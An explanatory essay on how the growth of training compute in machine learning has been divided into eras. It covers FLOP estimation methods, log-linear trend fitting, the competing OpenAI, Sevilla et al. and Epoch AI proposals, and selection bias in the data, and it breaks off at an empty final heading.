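# Eras in the History of Machine-Learning Training Compute

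## What training compute is and what counts as an era

A machine-learning system contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In the simplest case, the computer runs an example through the system, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Training the learning programs of the 1950s took around ten thousand operations. Training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, the largest total known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of such figures.

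That is growth of more than 22 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten) in about seventy years. Several groups have tried to divide this growth into eras, and have found two, three or four, or a single trend for the years since 2010. Some of the disagreement comes from the data, but a good part comes from the word "era", which has been used for at least three different patterns. Evidence for one pattern may not be evidence for another.

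### What the count includes

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, explains how it counts them. Multiplying an input by a parameter and adding the result to a running sum counts as two FLOP. An operation on low-precision numbers counts the same as one on high-precision numbers, although it takes fewer computing resources. Epoch AI counts whole-number operations instead for old machines that worked in whole numbers. The total for a model built on an existing one includes the compute used to train the existing model, but fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) goes in a separate column.

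FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second measures a speed, but the literature often writes "FLOPS" for both. OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, uses a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the computation a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A standard laptop would need about a year to do that much, according to Lohn and Musser (2022), whose policy brief is also called *AI and Compute*. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

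*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only the compute used in a system's final training run. Developers usually train a system several times to find good settings, but they rarely publish how much compute those attempts used. Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), gives measurability as the main reason for leaving them out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A developer that moved money from final runs to experiments would therefore flatten the training-compute curve while its total compute use kept rising.

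### Why forecasters track it

In its 2018 post, OpenAI focused on compute partly because it is easy to quantify, unlike the other two drivers of AI progress, better algorithms and data. It counted operations per model, rather than chip speed or data centre capacity, because limits on spreading one training run over many chips had kept models well below the size that the world's hardware could in principle support. The per-model figure was therefore the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Epoch AI went further in its 2024 article *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, calling compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

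Training compute is an imperfect predictor of progress. OpenAI's post lists important results that needed little compute, among them the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, breaking what Epoch AI describes as a pattern of scaling up about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers can also get better answers by using more compute after training, while the model is in use. Measures of training compute don't include this.

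Legislators have taken up the measure too. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as one mark of a general-purpose AI model, and above 10^25 FLOP the EU's AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, according to the guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduces. At 5x a year the largest models cover the distance between those two lines in just under three years. Epoch AI has done a similar sum for 10^26 FLOP: the first notable model in its data to pass that mark was Grok-3, in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. ("Notable" is Epoch AI's label for systems that are highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used.)

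### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

If an ordinary chart showed Grok 4 as a bar one metre tall, GPT-3 would stand 0.6 millimetres high. AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012 that drew wide attention to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), would come to about a nanometre. Nobody could read a trend off such a chart. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same height, so the step from 10^4 to 10^5 takes up as much room as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, and growth by a constant yearly factor becomes a straight line. The equation of that line is the log-linear model:

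log10 C = a + b·t

C is training compute in FLOP and t is time in years. The constant a is the height of the line at the date chosen as t = 0, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude per year. Real systems fall above and below the line, so analysts choose the a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors on the logarithmic scale.

Both of the usual ways of quoting a growth rate follow from b. After one year the logarithm has risen by b, so compute has grown by a factor of 10^b. Doubling means a rise of log10 2, or 0.301, which takes 0.301/b years:

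yearly factor = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / b

Four doubling times keep coming back in this literature.

| Doubling time | Slope b (OOM a year) | Yearly factor | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3 months | 0.17 | 1.5x | 50x |
| 10.7 months | 0.34 | 2.2x | 2,400x |
| 5.7 months | 0.63 | 4.3x | 2.2 million x |
| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5x | 42 billion x |

Converting growth rates from the doubling time is safer than converting from the slope, because published slopes are often rounded. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.3 OOMs a year and a doubling time of 10.7 months, but a slope of exactly 0.3 would mean a doubling time of 12 months. The same rate can also be expressed in different units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth of the largest language models since 2020 in three equivalent forms: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months and 0.7 OOMs a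 year.

### Three things "a new era" can mean

Suppose that one notable system appears each year and that training compute, in arbitrary units, runs 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 640, 2,560, 10,240. It doubles yearly up to the fifth system and quadruples yearly after that. This is a *change of growth rate*. The slope b rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the two lines meet without a gap (a "kinked" exponential). Showing that the change happened requires enough systems over enough years on each side of the break to estimate both slopes, and the slopes have to differ by more than their margins of error. The date of the break will remain uncertain because the lines separate gradually. The new line is only twice as high as the old one would have been after one year, and eight times as high after three. If individual systems lie up to a factor of ten off the trend, the change will take several years to become visible.

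In the series 10, 20, 40, 80, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, compute doubles every year except one, when it grows a hundredfold. This is a *jump in level*, or discontinuity, in which a shifts by about two orders of magnitude and b stays the same. Because the slope doesn't change, finding the jump requires comparing systems published just before the date with those published just after. The new level must also hold, since a single 8,000 followed by 320 and 640 would only be an outlier. The average growth rate calculated from only the first and last numbers is 3.8x a year, although the series did not grow at that rate in any year.

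In the third pattern, the original series continues as 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640, but from the fifth year a second system appears beside it each year, at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000. The field has *split into two groups*. Identifying a split requires comparing systems of the same date and finding two clusters with few systems between them, the lower of which still follows the old line. A dataset of only record-breaking systems is not enough, because its values would be 10, 20, 40, 80, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000. These look the same as a jump because they leave out the half of the field that stayed on the old line.

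Sorting systems by compute can make a single trend look like two. Suppose the compute of one broad group of systems rises at a steady rate. If we label the top fifth of each year "large" and fit one line to those systems and another to the rest, the lines will be roughly parallel with a gap between them, even though nothing split. An argument for a split therefore needs either a range of compute that contained few systems before the sorting began, or something other than compute that distinguishes the upper group, such as who paid for the systems and why.

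There may also be no eras at all. In the series 10, 20, 60, 240, 1,200, the yearly factor rises from 2 to 3 to 4 to 5. The series has no natural boundary, but a program told to fit two straight lines to it will still return a break date. Epoch AI's 2024 article tried a smoothly accelerating curve of this general kind, called hyperbolic growth, alongside the simple, kinked and discontinuous exponentials.

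### Who proposed which division

| Proposal | Division | What marks the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Four eras: before 2012, 2012–2014, 2014–2016, 2016–2017 | The chips in use and how many of them one run could employ |
| OpenAI, addendum of 2019 | Two eras: 1959–2012, and 2012 onwards | A change of growth rate |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Three eras, beginning in 1952, about 2010 and late 2015 | A change of growth rate about 2010, then a split into large-scale and regular-scale models |
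| Epoch AI, 2024 | One recent trend of 4-5x a year, 2010 to May 2024 | None for notable models as a whole; a possible slowdown about 2018 among the largest |

These proposals conflict less than their different numbers of eras (four, two, three and one) suggest. OpenAI's four eras describe how researchers trained their systems, so they fit none of the three patterns, and in the same post OpenAI fitted a single 3.4-month doubling time to the years from 2012. Epoch AI's single trend starts in 2010, which leaves room for a boundary at that date, and Epoch AI notes in the article that growth before 2010 looked markedly different.

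The main dispute is about what happened afterwards. In Sevilla and colleagues' account, the Deep Learning trend continues after 2015 with the Large-Scale trend running above it, so the last two eras overlap. They called this framing tentative, and Epoch AI's summary lists it among the paper's more speculative contributions. In the 2024 article, Epoch AI refers to the 2022 paper as its own earlier work and recommends a single figure for both notable models and the largest ones.

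### Which past years to extrapolate from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes extending compute trends as an established forecasting method. The method projects the growth rate from a past period into the future, so the forecast depends heavily on which period is chosen. For example, starting from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a five-year projection gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP if compute doubles every 10.7 months, 1.5 × 10^29 if it doubles every 5.7 months, and 2 × 10^31 if it doubles every 3.4 months. In 2022, anyone forecasting the largest models faced a real choice between the first two rates, because Sevilla and colleagues reported the slower rate for the large-scale group and the faster one for the field as a whole.

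Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling trend from a model that would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. They found that the cost of the largest training run would pass the GDP of the United States in June 2026, and concluded that the trend could not continue. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027. From the same starting cost and at constant prices, a doubling time of 5.7 months would have delayed this to about 2029, and one of 10.7 months to about 2036.

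Forecasts of what AI systems can do also depend on this choice. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long a software task takes a human when an agent can complete it half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, the projected arrival of month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033. The result depends on a contestable assumption, which they state, that better algorithms come from experimental compute and not from research labour. Their compute figure covers experiments as well as training runs.

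The right way to forecast depends on which of the three patterns occurred. After a change of growth rate, data from before the break don't help estimate the new slope and should be left out. After a jump, the earlier data are still good evidence about the slope, but it's a mistake to fit one line across the gap; the forecast should keep the old rate and start from the new level. After a split, the choice of data depends on the question. A forecast of what an ordinary notable system will use in five years can draw on all the data since the last change of rate, but a forecast for the largest systems can use only the upper group, which has fewer systems over fewer years and so gives a much less certain slope.

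## How past systems' compute is estimated and which systems are counted

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so researchers have to estimate it from what the papers do include. In the appendix to its 2018 post, OpenAI described two ways to do this. The first uses the system's design and the amount of data, and the second uses the chips and how long they ran. Sevilla and colleagues used both methods for their 2022 dataset, and Epoch AI still uses them.

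### Counting the operations

A neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Running an example through the network (the forward pass) takes two FLOP per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so one training example costs as much as three forward passes. Developers usually go through the whole dataset several times, and each time through is an epoch. The total is

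training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

AlexNet's developers used 1.2 million images and 90 epochs, and a forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps:

1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days at 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each. The small difference presumably comes from rounding in the 0.75.

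An image network like AlexNet applies the same parameters at many places in the picture, so it has far more connections than parameters. In a Transformer language model the two numbers are roughly equal, and the formula shortens to 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.

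Epoch AI and OpenAI have both estimated the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer to get 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass, then multiplied by three and by the 7.5 billion tokens processed in training, which gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days converts to 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, about 10% more.

### Multiplying chips by time

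The second method requires no knowledge of the architecture:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It stays well below one because chips sit idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips. AlexNet took between five and six days on two GTX 580s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that also suit neural networks. Each has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. With 5.5 days and a utilisation of 33%, the estimate is

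2 × 5.5 × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% above the operation count.

Utilisation is the weak point of these estimates because few papers report it. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs (general-purpose processors), based on its own experience. In a 2022 guide to estimating training compute, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else, though they were unsure of the best rate. These guesses look reasonable. Malik's *CPSC 573 Final Project* (2026), a student's analysis of Epoch AI's database, found recorded utilisation for 61 models, with a mean of 37% and a range of 17% to 56%. Assuming 33% would have been wrong by less than a factor of two for each of them. But developers may be more likely to report utilisation when it is high.

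OpenAI computed both estimates wherever it could, as a check. Its published examples, in petaflop/s-days, include these five:

| System | Operation count | Chips and time | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

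The two estimates agree well, partly because OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 50% for Deep Speech 2. At the usual 33%, the second estimate would have been little more than half of the first. Outsiders rarely know a system's real utilisation, but OpenAI probably did in this case, because Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, was also the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper.

Some estimates depend on a much bigger guess. The paper on Google's neural translation system described training on 96 GPUs for nine days. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, and got 79 petaflop/s-days, the largest of the calculations it printed. That multiplier could make the figure too high or too low by a factor of three.

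Newer chips add another uncertainty because their peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers they work with. In one example from Epoch AI, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single GPU but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. These omissions alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, mainly because of uncertainties like this.

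Epoch AI may not know the architecture or hardware of a closed commercial model. In such cases, it sometimes estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with the observed score would normally have needed. This method would overestimate compute for a developer with unusually efficient methods, so for the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

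### How wrong the figures are, and what that does to a trend

OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two to three for systems after 2012. For older systems it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because computers varied more and many papers omitted details of the machine. Sevilla and colleagues compared the two methods on a few papers and expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. Epoch AI now grades each entry and treats the grades as 90% intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 31. GPT-4 is graded Speculative because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. A Speculative interval spans about three orders of magnitude, equivalent to five years of growth at 4x a year. However, the grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters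 and dataset size), so the compute estimate may be more certain than its grade indicates.

These errors do less damage to a trend line than one might expect. Sevilla and colleagues measured the uncertainty of their slopes with a bootstrap: they drew 1,000 random samples from their own data, fitted a line to each, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. To allow for estimation error, they also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2. Errors of this kind push some systems up and others down, regardless of date. They don't tilt the line in any particular direction, but they make its slope less certain. The standard error of the slope b is approximately

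s / (σ × √n)

where s is the scatter of systems around the line in orders of magnitude, σ is the standard deviation of their publication dates in years, and n is the number of systems. Suppose the true scatter is one order of magnitude. Random factors between ½ and 2 have a standard deviation of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and independent scatters add as squares, so s rises from 1 to √(1 + 0.17²), or about 1.015. The interval grows by 1.5%. If every estimate were merely Likely it would grow by about 17%, and if every estimate were Speculative by about 35%. Most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between systems of the same date. With 15 systems instead of 100, or where an argument turns on one record-breaking model, a single bad estimate matters much more.

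An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope is wrong only if the error changes over time. If real utilisation had doubled over ten years while analysts kept assuming 33%, they would have underestimated the slope by 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a measured slope of about 0.6 since 2010. If estimates for the older systems were ten times too high in 1952 and gradually became correct by 2010, correcting them would shorten the doubling time from 21.3 months to a little over 19, which is still much longer than the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010.

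### Which systems count

Jaime Sevilla recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), that the dataset began before Epoch AI existed. He and Pablo Villalobos were frustrated that people discussed AI progress with so few numbers, so they started recording the size and training resources of the models in about a hundred important papers. The 2022 paper included 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis and the ten older ones OpenAI added in a 2019 addendum.

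Each of those 123 "milestone" systems generally had to include a learning component, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. Citations take years to accumulate, so Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards. They therefore applied a looser standard to the most recent systems, which have the most influence on any view of the current trend.

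They also left out a few systems that used very little compute, defined as those more than two standard deviations below the average, on the logarithmic scale, of models published within a year and a half. This removed five of the 123, often from new areas of research such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They had first picked out the outliers by eye and then chose a threshold to match. Most such work is recent, so leaving it out probably lifts the recent end of the line slightly. (They chose the line between large-scale and regular-scale models in a similar way, which matters more for their third era.)

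The criteria have since changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from 2023–24, kept the threshold of 1,000 citations, but its current documentation, *Inclusion*, requires over 5,000. A model now also qualifies if it has a million monthly users, or if its training compute cost more than both $1 million in 2023 dollars and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Epoch AI's staff can add others at their discretion. The cost rule is a problem for studying trends because it admits models for using a lot of compute. It can have little effect on the 1990s, when training runs cost far less than $1 million, but it adds expensive models in recent years and so tends to steepen the trend line.

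The data have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the 2024 article behind the 4-5x figure, used 333 estimates for the years since 2010. The whole database had passed 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but most of them may lack a training-compute figure. When Malik examined the file in March 2026, only 1,379 of its 3,237 entries, or 43%, had one. If that share has held, the larger database contains about 1,600 such figures. Epoch AI classed just 981 models as notable in March, and many of the others come from specialised fields, including 375 from biology.

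### When selection bends the line

Suppose that the compute of all systems grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, with a scatter of one order of magnitude around the trend. A dataset that always includes only the upper half of systems by compute gives a trend line with the right slope, but about 0.8 orders of magnitude too high. If the compilers instead start by including systems of every size and gradually become more selective, until after ten years they include only the upper half, the end of the line rises by 0.8 orders of magnitude while the start stays in place. The estimated slope is then 0.58 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, and the doubling time is 6.2 months instead of 7.2. Collecting more systems in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

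Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to contain more low-budget work from little-cited papers. If these additions were spread evenly across all periods, only the height of the trend lines would change. But obscure papers are easier to find from recent years than from the 1970s, so they expected the additions to make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer. They expected the doubling time for recent years to become shorter, because the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than the others.

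The second prediction has been partly tested. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4x a year, a doubling time of 5.6 months, which is practically the same as in the much smaller 2022 dataset. This agreement suggests that the earlier dataset's size did not distort the estimate much. It is weaker evidence against selection bias, because the later dataset grew out of the earlier one and both could share the same bias.

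The 2022 paper lists three such biases: towards academic publications, towards work in English, and towards models that its compilers thought notable. Sevilla and colleagues weren't much worried about language, because researchers publish most notable work in English. They were more concerned that selecting for notability favours large and recent models, which they thought made their doubling times too long. Their regressions support this only for the later years. From 2016 to 2022 the doubling time is 6.7 months with the large-scale models and 5.9 months without them, but from 2010 to 2022 it is 5.6 months either way. Two effects probably cancel out over the longer period. Compute grows slowly among the large-scale models, but these models all come late and so raise the end of the fitted line.

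Coverage also changes around 2010, the same time as the acceleration in training compute. In June 2026, Epoch AI had only 215 models from before 2010, taken mainly from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search, against 3,306 from later. This change in coverage is unlikely to explain the acceleration, because the acceleration is so large. Over twelve years, doubling every 5.7 months instead of every 21.3 months adds more than five orders of magnitude of growth, and selection would have had to drift by that much, year after year, to produce the same effect. Selection is harder to rule out as an explanation for the proposed split of 2015-2016, which concerns a gap of about two orders of magnitude between systems of the same date.

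The bias towards academic publications has become a bigger problem as companies have stopped publishing details. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes 70 notable base models for 2023, but only 44 have known training compute. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora among the models left out of an analysis because their compute is unknown. If the missing models are mostly the largest, the trend line is too flat at its recent end, and the problem is worse for 2026 models. The database also leaves out many smaller models because they aren't considered notable. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, Epoch AI counted only 156 as notable. Leaving out smaller models raises the trend line. Nobody can tell from the published data which effect is stronger. In *Please Report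 Your Compute*, Epoch AI asks researchers to report their compute consistently.

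## Small samples of headline results: OpenAI's eras and the apparent halt after 2018

The first measurements of growth in training compute relied on a few hand-picked systems. OpenAI's chart, published on 16 May 2018, showed fifteen, from systems such as AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs that taught themselves board games, in late 2017. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and the best-fitting line gave a doubling time of 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, OpenAI's version of Moore's law, would have given only a 7-fold increase.

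OpenAI's post originally made a different comparison with Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), written the day after the post appeared, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law. At the Moore's law rate, compute would have increased 12-fold. The fitted line had a doubling time of 3.43 months in both versions of the post.

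### What fifteen systems can pin down

OpenAI described its trend as growth in the largest training runs, and Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, took it to describe the largest experiment of each year. But the sample also includes smaller runs. Training ResNets, the image networks of December 2015, took 0.117 petaflop/s-days, less than half as much as Deep Speech 2 in the same month. Training DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, took 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total from the year before. A very low point near the start of a series makes the fitted line steeper, just as a very high point near the end does.

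No single system produced the fast growth, but the rate is much less certain than "3.4 months" suggests. OpenAI published estimates for eleven of the fifteen systems, and its 300,000-fold figure implies that AlphaGo Zero used roughly 2,000 petaflop/s-days. A line fitted to these twelve systems, dated by first publication, gives a doubling time of 3.2 months, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.3 months. Without AlphaGo Zero the doubling time is 3.6 months, and without DQN as well it is 4.1 months.

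Sevilla and colleagues later fitted a line to 31 systems from the same years, September 2012 to December 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Their selection was less biased towards expensive projects than OpenAI's, so this is decent evidence that compute grew about that fast in those years, but not that it would keep growing at that rate afterwards. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but warned that no one could tell from past growth how long it would last.

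### Four eras of technique

OpenAI introduced its four eras with the words "looking at the graph we can roughly see". It didn't fit a separate line to each era or test where the boundaries should go.

| Years | Typical training method for large results | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning | No figure given |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each rated at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP per second | 0.001–0.1 |
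| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each rated at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP per second | 0.1–10 |
| 2016–2017 | Methods that spread work over many more chips; TPUs (Google's own AI chips); faster links between chips | No figure given |

The upper limit for each period in the table is roughly the amount of compute that the biggest common hardware set-up could deliver in a few weeks. Running at a third of their peak speed, eight GPUs rated at 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second take 19 days to reach 0.1 petaflop/s-days, and a hundred GPUs rated at 10^13 take 30 days to reach 10.

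From 2014 to 2016, the main obstacle was the diminishing return on data parallelism, in which each chip works on different training examples and the chips pool their results to adjust the parameters. Adding chips means using more examples for each adjustment (a larger batch), and beyond a certain size the extra examples barely improve the adjustment. OpenAI names three methods that raised this limit: a way of training with huge batches; expert iteration, in which a program searches for better moves than it would choose unaided and learns from them, with many machines able to search at once; and architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs.

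Google's Neural Architecture Search is a good example because OpenAI published its calculation. The search trained 12,800 small networks, each needing about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's total. Together they needed 22 petaflop/s-days. The networks could train independently, so the researchers could use 800 GPUs at once for 28 days. The result belongs near the top of the chart if the "system" is the whole search, but near the bottom if it is one network.

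These eras don't imply any break in growth. Each of the two ranges in the table spans a factor of 100, and a steady 3.4-month doubling multiplies compute by about 130 in two years. The middle two eras are therefore roughly what one would get by dividing a single steady trend into two-year pieces. OpenAI's original chart had almost no data for the years before 2012.

### Older results and the missing winters

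In a November 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI added about ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that they dated to 1959. Until 2012, training compute in these results doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. OpenAI now saw "two distinct eras", before and after that year.

The older estimates are rough, but a tenfold error in the perceptron estimate would only move the doubling time to about 21 or 27 months. The date of the change is much less certain, because 2012 is where the older sample meets the newer one and OpenAI didn't report trying any other year.

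OpenAI also noticed that the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, had left no visible mark. These winters are usually dated to the mid-to-late 1970s and the years around 1990. OpenAI concluded that booms and busts had only a small effect on training compute, but the data are too thin to support this. The next system on its chart after the perceptron is NETtalk, a 1987 program that learned to pronounce English text. The whole first winter falls within that 28-year gap, so the chart would look the same if growth had stopped for a decade and then caught up.

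The chart includes a few systems from the second winter, including NETtalk, the self-driving program ALVINN and the backgammon program TD-Gammon. But a tenfold error in a compute estimate equals more than six years of growth at the old rate, so a pause of several years could easily go unnoticed. Much of the money in the 1980s boom also went into expert systems, which follow rules written by people. The chart leaves them out because it covers only systems that learn, as OpenAI notes in a footnote.

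### The record stops moving

Alex Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (April 2021) added his own estimates for recent large systems to OpenAI's chart from nearly three years earlier. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest run he knew of, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it, and that returning to it would take a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

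A comparison of records depends heavily on a few estimates, and readers immediately disputed one of Lyzhov's. He had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about level with AlphaGo Zero. A commenter called Bucky pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. That calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents at once for 14 days. Lyzhov replied that DeepMind had trained them one after another, and he based his own figure on a later paper, which described 12 agents trained for 44 days. About two years later another commenter, Robi Rahman, lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22, arguing that Lyzhov had confused single TPU chips with boards that carry several.

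The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest. If the highest had been right, the record would have risen 12-fold in about two years, and nobody would have described a halt. Rahman's correction doesn't weaken Lyzhov's argument, since it puts AlphaStar even further below the record.

Lohn and Musser also looked at GPT-3 but concluded the opposite, that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. Yet by their own figures, a training run on the trend line would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, and GPT-3 used 3,640. That is a 5.5-fold gap, which puts GPT-3 about eight months behind the trend at that growth rate.

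The two readings can both be right about May 2020, because Lyzhov compared GPT-3 with an earlier record, while Lohn and Musser compared it with a trend line. Extended back to October 2017, their line is at about 36 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used more than 50 times that, which put it about 20 months ahead of the trend. GPT-3 came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero but was about eight months behind the trend, so the increase in compute between the two systems was equal to only about three months of growth at the trend's rate. That is less than one doubling, as Lyzhov found.

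### How one early system can produce both rates

Invented numbers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the largest project of each year would normally use 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 units of compute, but one unusually expensive project in the fourth year uses 50,000. The record then runs 1, 10, 100, 50,000, 50,000, 100,000. It doubles every 2.3 months on average between the first and fourth years, but only once in the two years after that. Every other project follows the same tenfold yearly growth.

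After an outlier sets a record, the record stays flat until ordinary projects catch up, and none of those projects counts as a record in the meantime. Sevilla and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied record-setting systems separately. They had only seven from 2016 to 2022. When they removed AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master, they had nine, because four systems that had used less compute than the AlphaGo programs now counted as records. The doubling time fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months, and the fitted line explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%. They warn against fitting trends to records at all, since a few outliers can easily dominate the result.

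Epoch AI likewise found that the two AlphaGo programs "single-handedly warp" the trend among the largest models, making growth look faster before them and slower afterwards. It left them out of its preferred analysis as unusual examples of machine learning, because most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from. That choice is reasonable, but Epoch AI made it after seeing the data. The simulated games were still part of training, and DeepMind paid for them.

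Even without outliers, a small sample can leave the growth rate very uncertain. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the training compute of OpenAI's five main GPT models and found growth of 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 62.6. That interval corresponds to doubling times from two to six months, which includes both OpenAI's 2018 rate and the much slower rate that Epoch AI recommends for the field.

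Part of Lyzhov's argument still holds. By April 2021, Lohn and Musser's trend line had reached about 40 times GPT-3's compute, and Lyzhov, reading OpenAI's chart, put the gap at 100 times. Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero itself would have given about 3,000 times. The size of the gap therefore depends on where the line starts, but even the smallest estimate amounts to 18 months of missing growth. The largest known run should normally lie above a line through a mixture of headline results, so when it lies that far below, the old pace has very probably ended. This supports Lyzhov's title much better than it supports a new doubling time of more than two years, the figure that Sevilla and colleagues took from his analysis. They attributed the disagreement between his rate and OpenAI's to small samples and to treating two groups of systems as one.

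### What headline results leave out

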